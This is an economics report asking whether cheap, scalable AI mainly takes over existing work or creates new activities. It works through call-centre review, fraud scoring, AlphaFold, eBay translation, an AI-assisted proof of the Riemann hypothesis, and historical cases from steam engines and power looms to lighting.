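# Does cheap AI create activities people never did, or only take over existing work?

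## The question and the economics it rests on

A company that runs a telephone support line can use artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. An AI system can answer the customers, which staff did before. Or staff can keep answering the phones while the system reads the transcript of every call afterwards and checks whether the employee greeted the caller, followed the rules and dealt with the complaint. Supervisors have always done a little of this checking. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), who work for a vendor of such software, write in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* that human reviewers usually examine under 5% of calls.

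The emergency call centre in Nashville, Tennessee, helps explain why the share is so small. Its staff review 3.32% of calls, some 2,000 to 2,300 a month, and a review takes 11.5 minutes on average, according to Chen, An and colleagues (2025), in *LogiDebrief*. That is full-time work for two or three people. Reviewing every call would take seventy or eighty, and few call centres would hire that many for the job. Chen and colleagues built an AI system meant to cover all the calls. By the time they published, it had helped to review 1,701, fewer than staff review by hand in a month, and they credit it with saving about 312 hours of work. That figure is right only if staff would have reviewed those same calls anyway. For any call that nobody would have reviewed, the system saved no time, and its contribution is whatever the review found.

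Economists call it substitution when a machine does a task that people were already doing. A new activity is something done with AI that nobody, paid or unpaid, was doing before. The question is which of the two accounts for most of AI's value.

One view is that AI mainly takes over existing work. Its gains are then mostly savings, which an economist can estimate by listing the work people do today and asking how much of it AI makes cheaper. Daron Acemoglu (2025) takes roughly this approach in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculating the gain to the whole economy from the share of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each, and finds that the gain is modest. Another view is that most of the value will come from work that nobody has yet found worth paying for. Sarah Friar (2026), the finance chief of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argues this in *The Work Now Within Reach*, under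 the heading "More work becomes worth doing". Friar's examples are a business fixing a process that used to take too much specialist time, or entering a market that it could not serve at a profit. Because Friar is selling the product, the essay is weak evidence about how much new work there is, but its reasoning is ordinary economics and can be judged on its merits.

If cheap AI only takes over existing work, the gain can't exceed today's wage bill, because savings on that work can't be more than it costs now. New activities have no such limit, and they don't directly take anyone's job.

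### What "cheap" and "scalable" mean

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Tokens from weak and strong models are different goods, so the cost of a fixed level of capability is a more useful measure than the price of a token. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured that cost for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025 it cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Just under eighteen months later an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question. The cost falls fastest when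 a level of performance is new (75-fold a year) and slows to less than fivefold a year after two years. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) shows that electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper at close to the average rate for AI.

The fall has several causes. Developers train small models to match older large ones, often by having them imitate the large model's reasoning. Models also reach answers in fewer tokens, and chips are improving. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025 one model used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. By December a newer model needed about 5 million, and although each token cost more, the total cost was about a third of the earlier model's. According to the same article, models trained by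 imitation tend to do better on tests than elsewhere, so the tests may overstate the fall.

Other measures give slower rates. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers. It covers posted prices across the whole range of models and adjusts for capability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, made a similar adjustment for models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, uses records from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, to report what American businesses actually paid.

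| Source | Price of what | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a fixed test score | Since 2023 | About 92% a year |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models on one marketplace, adjusted for quality | 2024 to 2026 | About 70% a year |
| Zhu | List prices of all tested models, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% a year |
| Roytburg | A million tokens as businesses bought them, whatever the model | March to September 2026 | 41% in six months, from $1.15 to 68 cents |

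These figures are less contradictory than they look. A buyer who switches every few months to the cheapest model that will do the job gets roughly the thirteenfold price fall. A buyer who keeps the same model gets almost none of it, because Zhu finds, as do Zhang and colleagues, that prices fall through the release of new models while old models stay at the same price. Ramp's figure isn't adjusted for quality, and part of its fall comes from firms switching to simpler models.

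Zhu also finds that the index did not fall between January and July 2026, and that the data do not establish any fall in the price of a completed task. Both findings ought to temper talk of collapsing prices. The evidence for the second is thin and leaves the question open, because it relies mainly on a single measurement of how many tokens each model uses, applied to earlier months. Still, the price of a completed task matters, because that is what a call centre buys, including failed attempts and the time spent checking the output. The cost of passing a test has clearly plunged, and the cost of finished work has probably fallen too, though nobody has measured well by how much.

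"Scalable" refers to quantity. A firm that wants a thousand more reviewers must find, train and house them, whereas adding a thousand copies of a model takes only computing capacity, and the copies work through the night and read far faster than people do. The capacity available for running AI agents, systems that carry out jobs of many steps on their own, grew an estimated 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project chip production through 2027 and calculate that today's most capable agents, running without pause, could supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye count only hours, and the quality of the agents' work varies. Still, all the present work of American offices would not keep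 that many agents busy, so much of the capacity would sit idle unless it were used for other work, some of it new.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of their own, up from less than one before June, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company also reports that agents' need for human help limits this number. Of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half needed a human to step in at least once. Because copies of a model are plentiful, the shortage is of people to direct them. Low unit prices can still add up to a large bill. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

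### Tasks, and four ways AI can change them

Economists who study automation divide jobs into tasks. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's expertise in performing tasks. A support agent's tasks might include answering calls, logging complaints, approving refunds and training new colleagues. In the task view, each task goes to the person or machine that does it at the lowest cost. A person's cost per unit is the hourly wage divided by the number of units done in an hour, and a machine's is its running cost per unit. A machine can therefore take over a task that people do better if it is cheap enough for the quality it delivers, while people keep the rest of the job.

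In Acemoglu's model, which is of this kind, AI can raise productivity through four channels. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them with examples, and the list below draws partly on those.

1. Automation: AI takes over a task from people, such as translating a routine letter or sorting incoming messages.
2. Help for workers within their tasks: a programmer gets ready-made pieces of code and concentrates on the parts that need thought.
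3. Improvement of tasks that machines already perform: a bank's software, which was already screening card payments for fraud, catches more of it.
4. New tasks: work comes into being that did not exist before. World Commerce Review's *Rebalancing AI* points to the factory and clerical jobs that grew up in the United States between about 1870 and 1970, while machines were moving workers off the farms.

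The AI system that reads every call is hard to place in this list. For the 3% or so of calls that supervisors used to review, it is automation. For the other 97%, it neither takes over a person's task nor helps a person with one, and it doesn't improve on an earlier machine. It fits most naturally in the fourth channel because the work is new, but the economists' examples of new tasks are work done by people, such as clerks and machinists, and no person does this work.

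### New work for people, and new work for machines

The phrase "new tasks" has caused a good deal of confusion. In the economics of automation, it usually means new work in which people have the advantage over machines. Economists use such tasks to explain why two centuries of machinery have not left everybody idle. When machines take over tasks, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect), and when new tasks for people appear, it rises again (the reinstatement effect). A new task that machines performed from the start would not contribute to the reinstatement effect.

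People who expect AI to create a lot of new work often mean work of that sort. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the neuroscience software firm CatalystNeuro, argues that much useful work needs only an adequate model run thousands of times. Its example is reading everything scientists have published on a subject, which nobody is proposing to hire people to do.

This report therefore calls the economists' kind a *new labour task* and uses *new activity* as the wider term for anything that nobody did before, whether a person or a machine does it now. Many new activities are not new labour tasks. If the system in Nashville begins to read every call, that is a new activity but not a new labour task. If its reports then lead the centre to employ someone to coach call-takers on the faults it finds, the coaching is a new labour task.

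Distinguishing these terms resolves some apparent disagreements. An economist who says that AI is creating few new tasks and an engineer who says that it is creating enormous numbers of new activities may both be right. The distinction also makes it easier to see that a great deal of new activity doesn't imply plenty of new jobs, and that having few new jobs doesn't imply that AI is only doing what people already did.

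"Nobody" here includes people who work for no pay. If a tenant used to write letters to the landlord and now has a chatbot write them, that is substitution, even though the tenant was never paid for doing it. The test applies to each piece of work rather than to the type of work. Supervisors have reviewed calls for decades, but reviewing a call that nobody would otherwise have reviewed is new.

### Why a lower price brings in new uses

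A demand curve, which shows how much of something people buy at each price, can illustrate the economics of the second claim. Suppose a call centre handles 60,000 calls a month, roughly as many as Nashville's, and reviewing a call by hand costs $6. (The dollar figures are invented to keep the sums easy.) Reviewing a call that ended in a formal complaint is worth a good deal to the manager, while reviewing a routine change of address is worth almost nothing. The most the manager would pay to have a call reviewed is that call's reservation price. Ranking the calls from the highest reservation price to the lowest gives the demand curve.

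Suppose the curve is a straight line, with the reservation price of the *q*th call equal to

*r*(*q*) = $6.20 − $0.0001 × *q*.

At $6 a review, the manager buys 2,000, because the 2,000th call has a reservation price of $6 and every later call has a lower one. If an AI system does the same review for 20 cents, the manager buys all 60,000, because the last call has a reservation price of 20 cents. Of those reviews, 2,000 are substitution and 58,000 are new activities. The monthly bill is still $12,000, so the change would not be visible from spending alone.

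The same reasoning works for any task. Call the cost of having a person do it *h*, the cost of having a machine do it *m*, and its reservation price *r*, and suppose that the machine is cheaper. Then

- if *m* < *h* ≤ *r*, somebody was already doing the task and the machine takes it over: substitution;
- if *m* ≤ *r* < *h*, the task was not worth a person's time and is worth a machine's: a new activity;
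- if *r* < *m*, the task stays undone.

How many tasks fall in the middle band depends on the shape of the demand curve. Economists summarise that shape as elasticity, which measures how strongly quantity responds to price. In the example, the price fell by a factor of thirty and the quantity rose by the same factor, so the elasticity was one and the bill did not change. That example assumed a straight line. If instead only the first 5,000 calls are of real interest, and a review of any other call is worth 10 cents, the same fall in price adds 3,000 reviews and the other 55,000 calls still go unheard. Both curves fit the 2,000 reviews at $6 that an observer could have seen before the price fell. Demand below $6 could not be observed then, because nobody could buy a review for less, and the two claims about AI disagree about that demand.

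The curve also limits the value of what a fall in price can add. Each of the new reviews is worth less than $6 to the manager, who would otherwise have bought it already. Activities that arise only because the price fell are therefore each worth less to the buyer than the least valuable work already being bought, and their total value is large only if there are many of them. Scalability can create new uses that are individually very valuable, because some work went undone when no sum would have produced enough people in time, such as eighty trained reviewers by tomorrow morning or an interpreter within a second at three at night. In those cases *h* was in effect infinite, so *r* has no upper limit.

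This assumes that an AI review is as good as a person's. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts, changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the employee's name or the politeness of a phrase. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped. Telling the models about past performance raised the flip rate to as much as 16.4%. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, but a manager who knows that a tenth of the verdicts depend on irrelevant details will pay less for each review, so the curve for AI reviews is lower.

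Demand for AI has grown as capability became cheaper. On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026. Some of that growth is customers arriving from elsewhere, and some may be agents that use more tokens for the same job. The rest is a mix of substitution and new activity. Token counts cannot be used to separate the two, because a token used on a call that a person would have answered is counted the same as one used on a call that nobody would have reviewed.

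## Telling a new activity from an old one done by machine

To separate substitution from new activity, we have to ask who would have done the work without AI, how much time or money it would have taken, and how much of it they would have done. For Nashville's emergency calls, supervisors would have done the work on about one call in thirty, spending eleven and a half minutes on each.

People tend not to ask how much of the work was done before, because knowing who did it seems to settle the matter, and so they overlook the other twenty-nine calls. The customer, a relative who is good with forms, or an older computer program may also have done the work.

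### Five kinds of answer

In its annual economic report, the White House (2024) distinguishes automation that only replaces labour from automation that raises output, and adds that some automation allows products that would never have been worth making by hand. That last group includes three rather different kinds, making five in all.

| Kind | Who would have done it without AI | At what price | How much |
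|---|---|---|---|
| The same work done by machine | The people who did it before | What they were paid | All of it |
| More of the same work | The same people | What they were paid | Some of it |
| Known work that nobody would pay for | People with the skill, had anyone hired them | More than the result is worth to any buyer | None |
| Work beyond any number of people | Nobody | No price would have bought it | None |
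| A new product | Nobody, because nobody offered it or asked for it | It had no price | None |

Translating a routine business letter with AI is usually the same work done by machine. Reviewing calls with AI is usually the same work done in greater volume. AI can also do known work that nobody would pay a person to do. For example, a local newspaper might want to know every time one of the forty parish councils in its county discussed flooding over the past decade. A trainee could read the minutes in a month or two, but no editor would assign a trainee to do it. Small apps that AI systems write for a single household also belong in this category, as do some rewrites of large programs that firms had put off for years.

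Work can be beyond any number of people because it has to happen too fast or because there is too much of it. Privacy can also rule people out. Someone who lets software search ten years of private messages for the name of a restaurant would not let a stranger do it. A new product is a different case, because nobody could have described the job beforehand.

The sorting matters because if buyers refused to pay people a given price for extra or already known work, that work is worth no more than that price to them. This limit doesn't apply to work that people can't do or to a new product, though either may still be worth very little.

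### Fraud scores and protein shapes

Visa has used neural networks to score card payments for fraud since 1993. In a 2019 press release, it said its system had scored all 127 billion payments on its network in 2018, each in about a millisecond, and that this helped banks prevent about $25 billion of fraud a year. Shop assistants did a little of this work in the 1960s and 1970s, when they looked up card numbers in printed lists of stolen cards and telephoned the bank about large purchases.

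People could not score every payment, mainly because they are too slow. Suppose a clerk needs 20 seconds to compare a payment with the cardholder's recent ones. Checking the payments of 2018 would have occupied about 350,000 clerks, at a cost of some $14 billion a year if each earned $20 an hour. That is less than the $25 billion of fraud that Visa estimates AI prevented, so cost alone does not rule the clerks out. But the checks would hold up the queue at the till, and a clerk with 20 seconds would surely miss fraud that the software catches. Visa's figure overstates what AI added, since banks would have caught some of that fraud with simpler rules, such as blocking a card that turns up in two countries within an hour.

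AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists want the shape because it explains much of what the protein does, and they traditionally find it by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), who built the system, wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins, and that a single structure takes months to years. By 2024 the public database of AlphaFold's predictions covered more than 214 million protein sequences, according to Varadi and colleagues, who help to run it. Determining that many structures by experiment would take 107 million years of laboratory work at six months each.

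However, the database contains predictions rather than measurements. Experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) reported confident predictions for 58%. The database also gives predicted shapes for the rest, but biologists should not rely on them.

AlphaFold's place among the five kinds depends on whether one counts its predictions singly or together. If a laboratory was about to crystallise a particular protein and now uses the prediction instead, the machine has taken over existing work. For most of the 214 million proteins, no laboratory would ever have tried. A biologist could always have been hired to work on any one of them for a few months, so each was known work that nobody would pay for. But no number of people could have completed the whole collection.

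### Search, recommendations and advertising

Google said in 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Before web search, a person with a question could ask a reference librarian, and in the 1990s Yahoo employed people to sort websites into a directory by hand. If a librarian took five minutes to pick the best ten pages for each query, Google's searches would occupy about 208 million librarians full time, more people than have jobs in the United States. Human workers could not do most of this searching. A small part of it replaces questions that librarians used to answer, and a larger part replaces looking something up at home in a telephone directory or an encyclopedia, which nobody was paid to do.

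The answer changes if "without AI" means without machine learning. For years Google ranked pages with formulas that its engineers adjusted by hand. In 2015 the company disclosed that a machine-learning system, RankBrain, was helping to interpret queries, including the 15% or so that Google had never seen before. RankBrain took over from older software. In such cases the activity counts as new or old just as it did under the older software, and only the improvement is due to AI.

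Recommendations have a more mixed past. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), written by two Netflix executives, attributes about 80% of the hours people watched to recommendations. It also estimates that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year, largely because fewer subscribers cancelled. The savings are the better measure of what the system added, because most viewers who clicked on a recommendation would otherwise have found something else to watch. The nearest human equivalents were the video shop assistant, who knew a few dozen regulars, and the television scheduler, who chose one film for everybody. Neither could choose separately for each of tens of millions of households every evening. Amazon, though, once employed editors to review books and choose which ones to feature. Brad Stone recounts in *The Everything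 Store* (2013) how an automated system called Amabot beat them in tests and took over their space on the site.

Advertising brought in $264.6 billion for Google and $160.6 billion for Meta in 2024, according to the annual reports of Alphabet and Meta. When a web page loads, the platform holds an auction among advertisers who have bid a price per click. It uses AI to predict how likely this particular reader is to click on each advertisement, then multiplies that probability by the bid. A shoe shop that bids $2 with a 1% chance of a click offers 2 cents for the showing, so it loses to a garden centre that bids 60 cents with a 5% chance and offers 3 cents. Real auctions also adjust for the quality of the advertisement. Newspaper staff used to decide which advertisements went beside which articles, but they decided once for all their readers.

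### Bresnahan's argument

In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), the Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan observes that AI was already used on a large scale in engines that match consumers with products and in user interfaces. These applications earned hundreds of billions of dollars without replacing people with machines in any task. Firms were putting more capital into tasks that machines already performed, which economists call capital deepening. Anyone who looked for AI's value only among human tasks that a machine could do more cheaply would have missed its most lucrative uses.

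Bresnahan does allow for substitution between whole systems, where one way of doing business displaces another and buyers switch at least as much for what the new one offers as for its cost. American newspapers, for example, earned $49 billion from advertising in 2005 and about $9 billion in 2020, by the Pew Research Center's estimate. Many of their advertising salesmen lost their jobs because advertisers moved to platforms that could choose a different advertisement for each reader, not because a program learned to do the salesmen's work. Choosing an advertisement for each reader was a new activity, but much of the platforms' revenue was not new spending.

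Why did AI pay off first in these companies? Bresnahan's answer is modularity, the degree to which a firm can change one part of itself without disturbing the others. Amazon could improve its recommendation engine and leave the rest of the shop much as it was. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, built a model of the idea. A retailer decides what to recommend and what to stock. A right recommendation is worth α by itself, and stock that matches the recommendation is worth γ. In a firm whose parts depend on each other, only getting both right pays, and it pays β, which is more than α + γ. The return is

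*R* = *m*(α*A* + γ*B*) + (1 − *m*)β*AB*,

where *A* is 1 if the recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong, *B* is 1 or 0 according to whether the stock matches, and *m* runs from 0 for a firm whose parts depend on each other completely to 1 for a fully modular one.

Without AI, the shop recommends its bestseller to everyone, so the stock manager knows what to order. That recommendation is right for a share ρ of customers. AI makes every recommendation right, but the manager cannot see the recommendations and keeps ordering the bestseller, so the stock matches them only a share ρ of the time. The results below use the invented values ρ = 0.4, α = 3, γ = 1 and β = 6.

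| | Modular firm (*m* = 1) | Interdependent firm (*m* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| AI chooses the recommendations | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| AI chooses them and the stock manager hears of each one | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The same AI, doing the same task equally well, is worth 1.2 to one firm and nothing to another until the second firm reorganises, which brings it a gain of 3.6. So asking what a task would have been worth without AI can give the wrong answer if the comparison holds everything around the task fixed.

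Bresnahan's *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), where GPT means "general-purpose technology", describes the early commercial uses of AI as narrow but extremely profitable, and argues that the rest of the economy needs further innovations before it can enjoy anything similar. In August 2024, on a panel transcribed in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bresnahan said that a couple of dozen companies had stunning applications, about 6% of American firms had one that management had heard of, and in the others somebody was experimenting. Carol Corrado, an economist on the same panel, suggested that success spreads slowly because a firm can copy a rival's algorithm at almost no cost but has to gather its own data. Adoption has grown a good deal since 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the claim that the early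 profits came from narrow uses has held up better.

AI appears to have affected workers' existing tasks even before chatbots. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023, and found that demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used employees' résumés to identify which firms were investing in AI, and found that those firms grew mainly by bringing out new products. These findings could both hold if AI was taking over tasks in many firms while the largest gains came from new products. Neither study shows how much of the growth was new to the economy, because a firm's new product may take customers from a competitor's old one.

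### Translation on eBay

In 2014 eBay introduced its own system for translating between English and Spanish, so that buyers in Latin America could find and understand listings from US sellers. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu treated the change as a natural experiment in *Does machine translation affect international trade?* and found that it raised exports on the platform by 10.9%. (Their working paper had estimated 17.5%, a figure that still circulates.) Exports can rise for many reasons, so they also looked at the length of the items' titles, since longer titles have more text to translate. MIT News reports that trade grew by 1.06% for each additional word. Brynjolfsson compared the overall effect on trade in these goods to making the world 26% smaller.

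This system replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator on eBay, so no translator lost work to it. Human judges accepted 82% of the Spanish titles before the change and 90% after. The 10.9% therefore measures the effect of better machine translation, and the effect of having translation at all could well be larger.

Without the machine, a seller would have needed a human translator, who at ten cents a word would charge about a dollar to translate a ten-word title into one language. A dealer in vintage guitars might well pay that, but someone selling a $4 phone case would not. Buyers with some English would have worked out the titles for themselves, and that unpaid effort counts as work people already did. A buyer's search also has to be translated in the instant before the results appear, which no human translator could do. So the system does some work that people did, some that nobody would have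 paid for, and some that no number of people could do.

Some of the extra trade on eBay may have replaced purchases elsewhere. A buyer in Bogotá who finds a guitar in Ohio might otherwise have bought one in Bogotá. The study was designed to measure trade on the platform, so we can't tell from it how much of the 10.9% was purchases that would not have happened anywhere.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

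In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from the formula that approximates it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of this limit that he had made with the company's model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. The communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified it the next day.

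Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis without AI for 167 years. The work paid poorly, although one institute had offered a million dollars for a proof. They were still trying when the claimed AI-assisted proof appeared. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that on the same day a colleague of Alessandro Masullo posted Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written by hand, and that readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the AI-assisted work, which describes a familiar sort of collaboration. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

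By the three questions, the proof of the hypothesis is old work, except that this time it succeeded. The questions don't cover when people would have done the work without AI. If somebody would have proved the hypothesis in 2060, AI brought the proof forward by 34 years. If nobody ever would have, the proof was beyond people. No one can know which is true. The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt, may contain more new activity than the famous proof, to the extent that nobody was working on those problems.

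The form of the proof looks like a better candidate for a new activity. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Mathlib, the library that Lean's users have built together over years, holds over a million lines by Lean's own description, so this one release was many times its size. But people had already used Lean to check research. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users in 2021 to validate a complicated proof of his. The result also did not depend on the proof's length, since a version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November and Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed it by computer.

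Mathematicians accepted the proof before anyone had understood it, which is unusual. Torres cites Terence Tao, who places it at the far end of a range that begins with proofs people can read, and Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling its ideas will take years. AI has finished the work of finding out whether Riemann was right, but much of the work of learning why remains, and people may do a good part of it.

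### How finely to describe the work

Whether fraud scoring counts as new depends on how it is described. Guarding against theft is older than money, and shop assistants once used a printed list to check whether card payments were genuine, but no person has ever scored a payment within a millisecond. All three descriptions are accurate. Any activity will seem old if it is described broadly enough, and new if it is described narrowly enough. Even translating a letter is new if the description specifies which letter and which day.

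A company selling an AI product has reason to describe an activity narrowly, which makes it seem new. Economists tend to make the opposite mistake and count new activities as old ones, because they work from lists of what people already do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked a representative survey of workers to detailed occupations and tasks, which is about as fine-grained as such measurement gets. But a list compiled from existing jobs has no entry for new work, so a worker who does some will probably report it under the closest old one. *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* (Noahpinion) also points out that it is much easier to think of a task people already do than one nobody has ever done.

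One way to tell them apart is to start by describing the result from the user's point of view, including a feature only if the user would miss it. Speed belongs in the description of fraud scoring because a shopper at the till would notice a 20-second wait. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, but nobody needed it to be, so its description should leave out the length. The next step is to ask what the user would do if the AI were no longer available. The activity is new if they would go without the result, rather than pay a person, do the job themselves or use an older program. This test does not depend on what anyone calls the work.

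Asking what people would do without a technology becomes a less reliable test as the technology ages. If web search disappeared tomorrow, most people who wanted a phone number would go without one, because few homes still have a telephone directory. In 1995 they would have looked in the directory. The fair comparison is with the options people had just before the technology arrived, adjusted for whatever would have changed anyway, and after twenty years that adjustment is mostly guesswork.

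### New to whom, and moved to whom

A sales manager who has never written code asks an AI system for a program that forecasts next month's orders, and gets one. The manager can now do something new, but if the firm's analyst used to produce the same forecast every month, this is substitution. People who report that AI lets them do things they never could are usually right about themselves, but someone else may already have been doing the work. The procedure is to check whether anybody would have done this piece of work without AI. If the firm never had an analyst or a forecast, the manager's program is a new activity, even though other businesses have long made forecasts.

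Work can also move from paid staff to unpaid users, and this can look like a new activity. In *This Is Why You’re Drowning in Busywork*, Frey (2026), an economist at Oxford, describes finding a rat in the garden. Frey would normally have called an exterminator, but asked ChatGPT, which suggested a cage trap baited with meat. Frey then did the work of setting the trap, with only advice from the machine. An observer could mistake this for a new activity, because Frey had not set traps before, or for a job taken over by a machine, because the exterminator lost a paid visit.

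Frey's larger example is laundry. In many nineteenth-century cities, even families who cooked and sewed for themselves paid a laundress. The washing machine, along with running water, electricity and detergent, ended that trade, and the customers began doing their own washing. They also washed more. Frey cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that households began to wash whole shirts instead of detachable collars, and changed the children's clothes every day instead of every week. Housewives had taken over the laundress's work and added more of the same work to meet a higher standard.

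Official statistics make it hard to tell new activities from old ones because they count only paid hours. Suppose a taxpayer with a chatbot spends four hours on a return that would take an accountant two. The two paid hours disappear and the return still gets filed, so measured productivity rises even though the job now takes twice as much human time. Adding up everyone's paid and unpaid hours, before and after, would correct this. Frey reports that roughly one in four Americans used AI to help with their taxes. That figure doesn't show how much work moved from accountants to taxpayers, because many of these people had never paid an accountant and were saving their own time.

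Some of what users now do for themselves is new. Frey mentions a family that used Claude to find duplicate charges and coding errors in a hospital bill, and got it down from $195,000 to under $33,000. Without Claude, they might never have hired a billing specialist. If so, the price can hardly have been the reason, because a saving of more than $162,000 would have covered almost any fee. More likely they did not know that the bill contained such errors, or that they could pay someone to find them. A reservation price assumes that buyers know roughly what the work is worth to them. When they don't, they may not buy valuable work even at a price they would gladly have paid had they known. A chatbot helps by making it easy to ask. Frey worries that it answers only what people ask, whereas a specialist would have noticed a billing code the patient never thought to question.

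## What steam, electricity, cash machines and spreadsheets did

Nobody can say yet how much of AI's value will come from new activities, because most uses of a new technology have yet to appear. Older technologies are easier to judge because historians have counted the coal that engines burned, the light that households bought and the tellers that banks employed. From these counts they can see roughly what people stopped doing and what they began to do.

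### Steam and coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal run out sooner, though many people in the country expected them to make it last longer. He reasoned that a furnace that needs less coal for each ton of iron makes iron cheaper, so people buy more of it, and the extra furnaces that ironmakers build to meet the demand can burn more coal than the better design saves. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox.

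The best example in the book is Scottish iron. Ironmakers there cut the coal they used per ton by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so their output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Saving coal was only one reason for this growth. Railways were buying iron at the time, and Scottish miners had found a rich new ore. Scotland also took business from English and Welsh furnaces. It made about a twentieth of Britain's pig iron in 1830 and about a quarter in 1860, while British output as a whole grew between five and six times. If every British furnace had cut its coal per ton by two-thirds, that growth would have roughly doubled the industry's coal use, far less than the tenfold rise in Scotland.

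Jevons did not estimate how much of the extra coal went to new uses, and the figures in his book don't allow it. About a third of the coal went on household fires, which were not new. The history of the steam engine does show how new uses came in. Thomas Savery's engine of 1698 wasted so much heat that, as Jevons put it, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Thomas Newcomen's engine could drain flooded mines that their owners had abandoned, but only where coal was very cheap, and for other jobs horses and wind cost less. Later engineers kept cutting the fuel needed. An average engine of about 1770 lifted 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal, and the best engine of the mid-nineteenth century lifted 80 million. Each improvement let steam take over more of the work that horses did. It also made some other work worth doing, such as reopening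 a flooded mine or pumping water to the highest houses in a town.

Jevons named three uses that a cheaper engine would open up: pumping city sewage out to fertilise farms, ploughing, and shipping. Shipping was the most successful, with steamships replacing the sailing ships that already carried the world's cargo. Steam ploughs worked on some large English farms, but horses pulled most ploughs until the petrol tractor arrived. Towns pumped sewage by steam, but selling it to farmers never earned the millions of pounds a year that Jevons expected.

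Cloth followed the same pattern as Scottish iron. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, reports in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that nineteenth-century power looms automated 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers rose. If each yard needed a fiftieth of the labour, mills must have been selling more than fifty times as much cloth. Some of it replaced cloth that people had woven at home, and most of the rest went to familiar uses, such as second shirts and curtains. In later work, Bessen found that this kind of growth ends. Once people had plenty of cloth, further automation cut textile jobs.

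These changes were slow. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its largest effect after 1850, more than seventy years after James Watt's first commercial engines.

### Light

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how long people since Babylonian times had to work to buy light, whether it came from oil, candles or electricity. For the Babylonian estimate, he burned sesame oil in an ancient lamp and measured the glow with a light meter. He compared the work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours, a little more light than an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour. A Babylonian worked about 41 hours for that much light, an English worker in 1800 about five hours, and an American in 1992 less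 than half a second. Nordhaus told NPR's *The History of Light* (2019) that improvements before about 1800 were "very modest", and that the pace then changed enormously.

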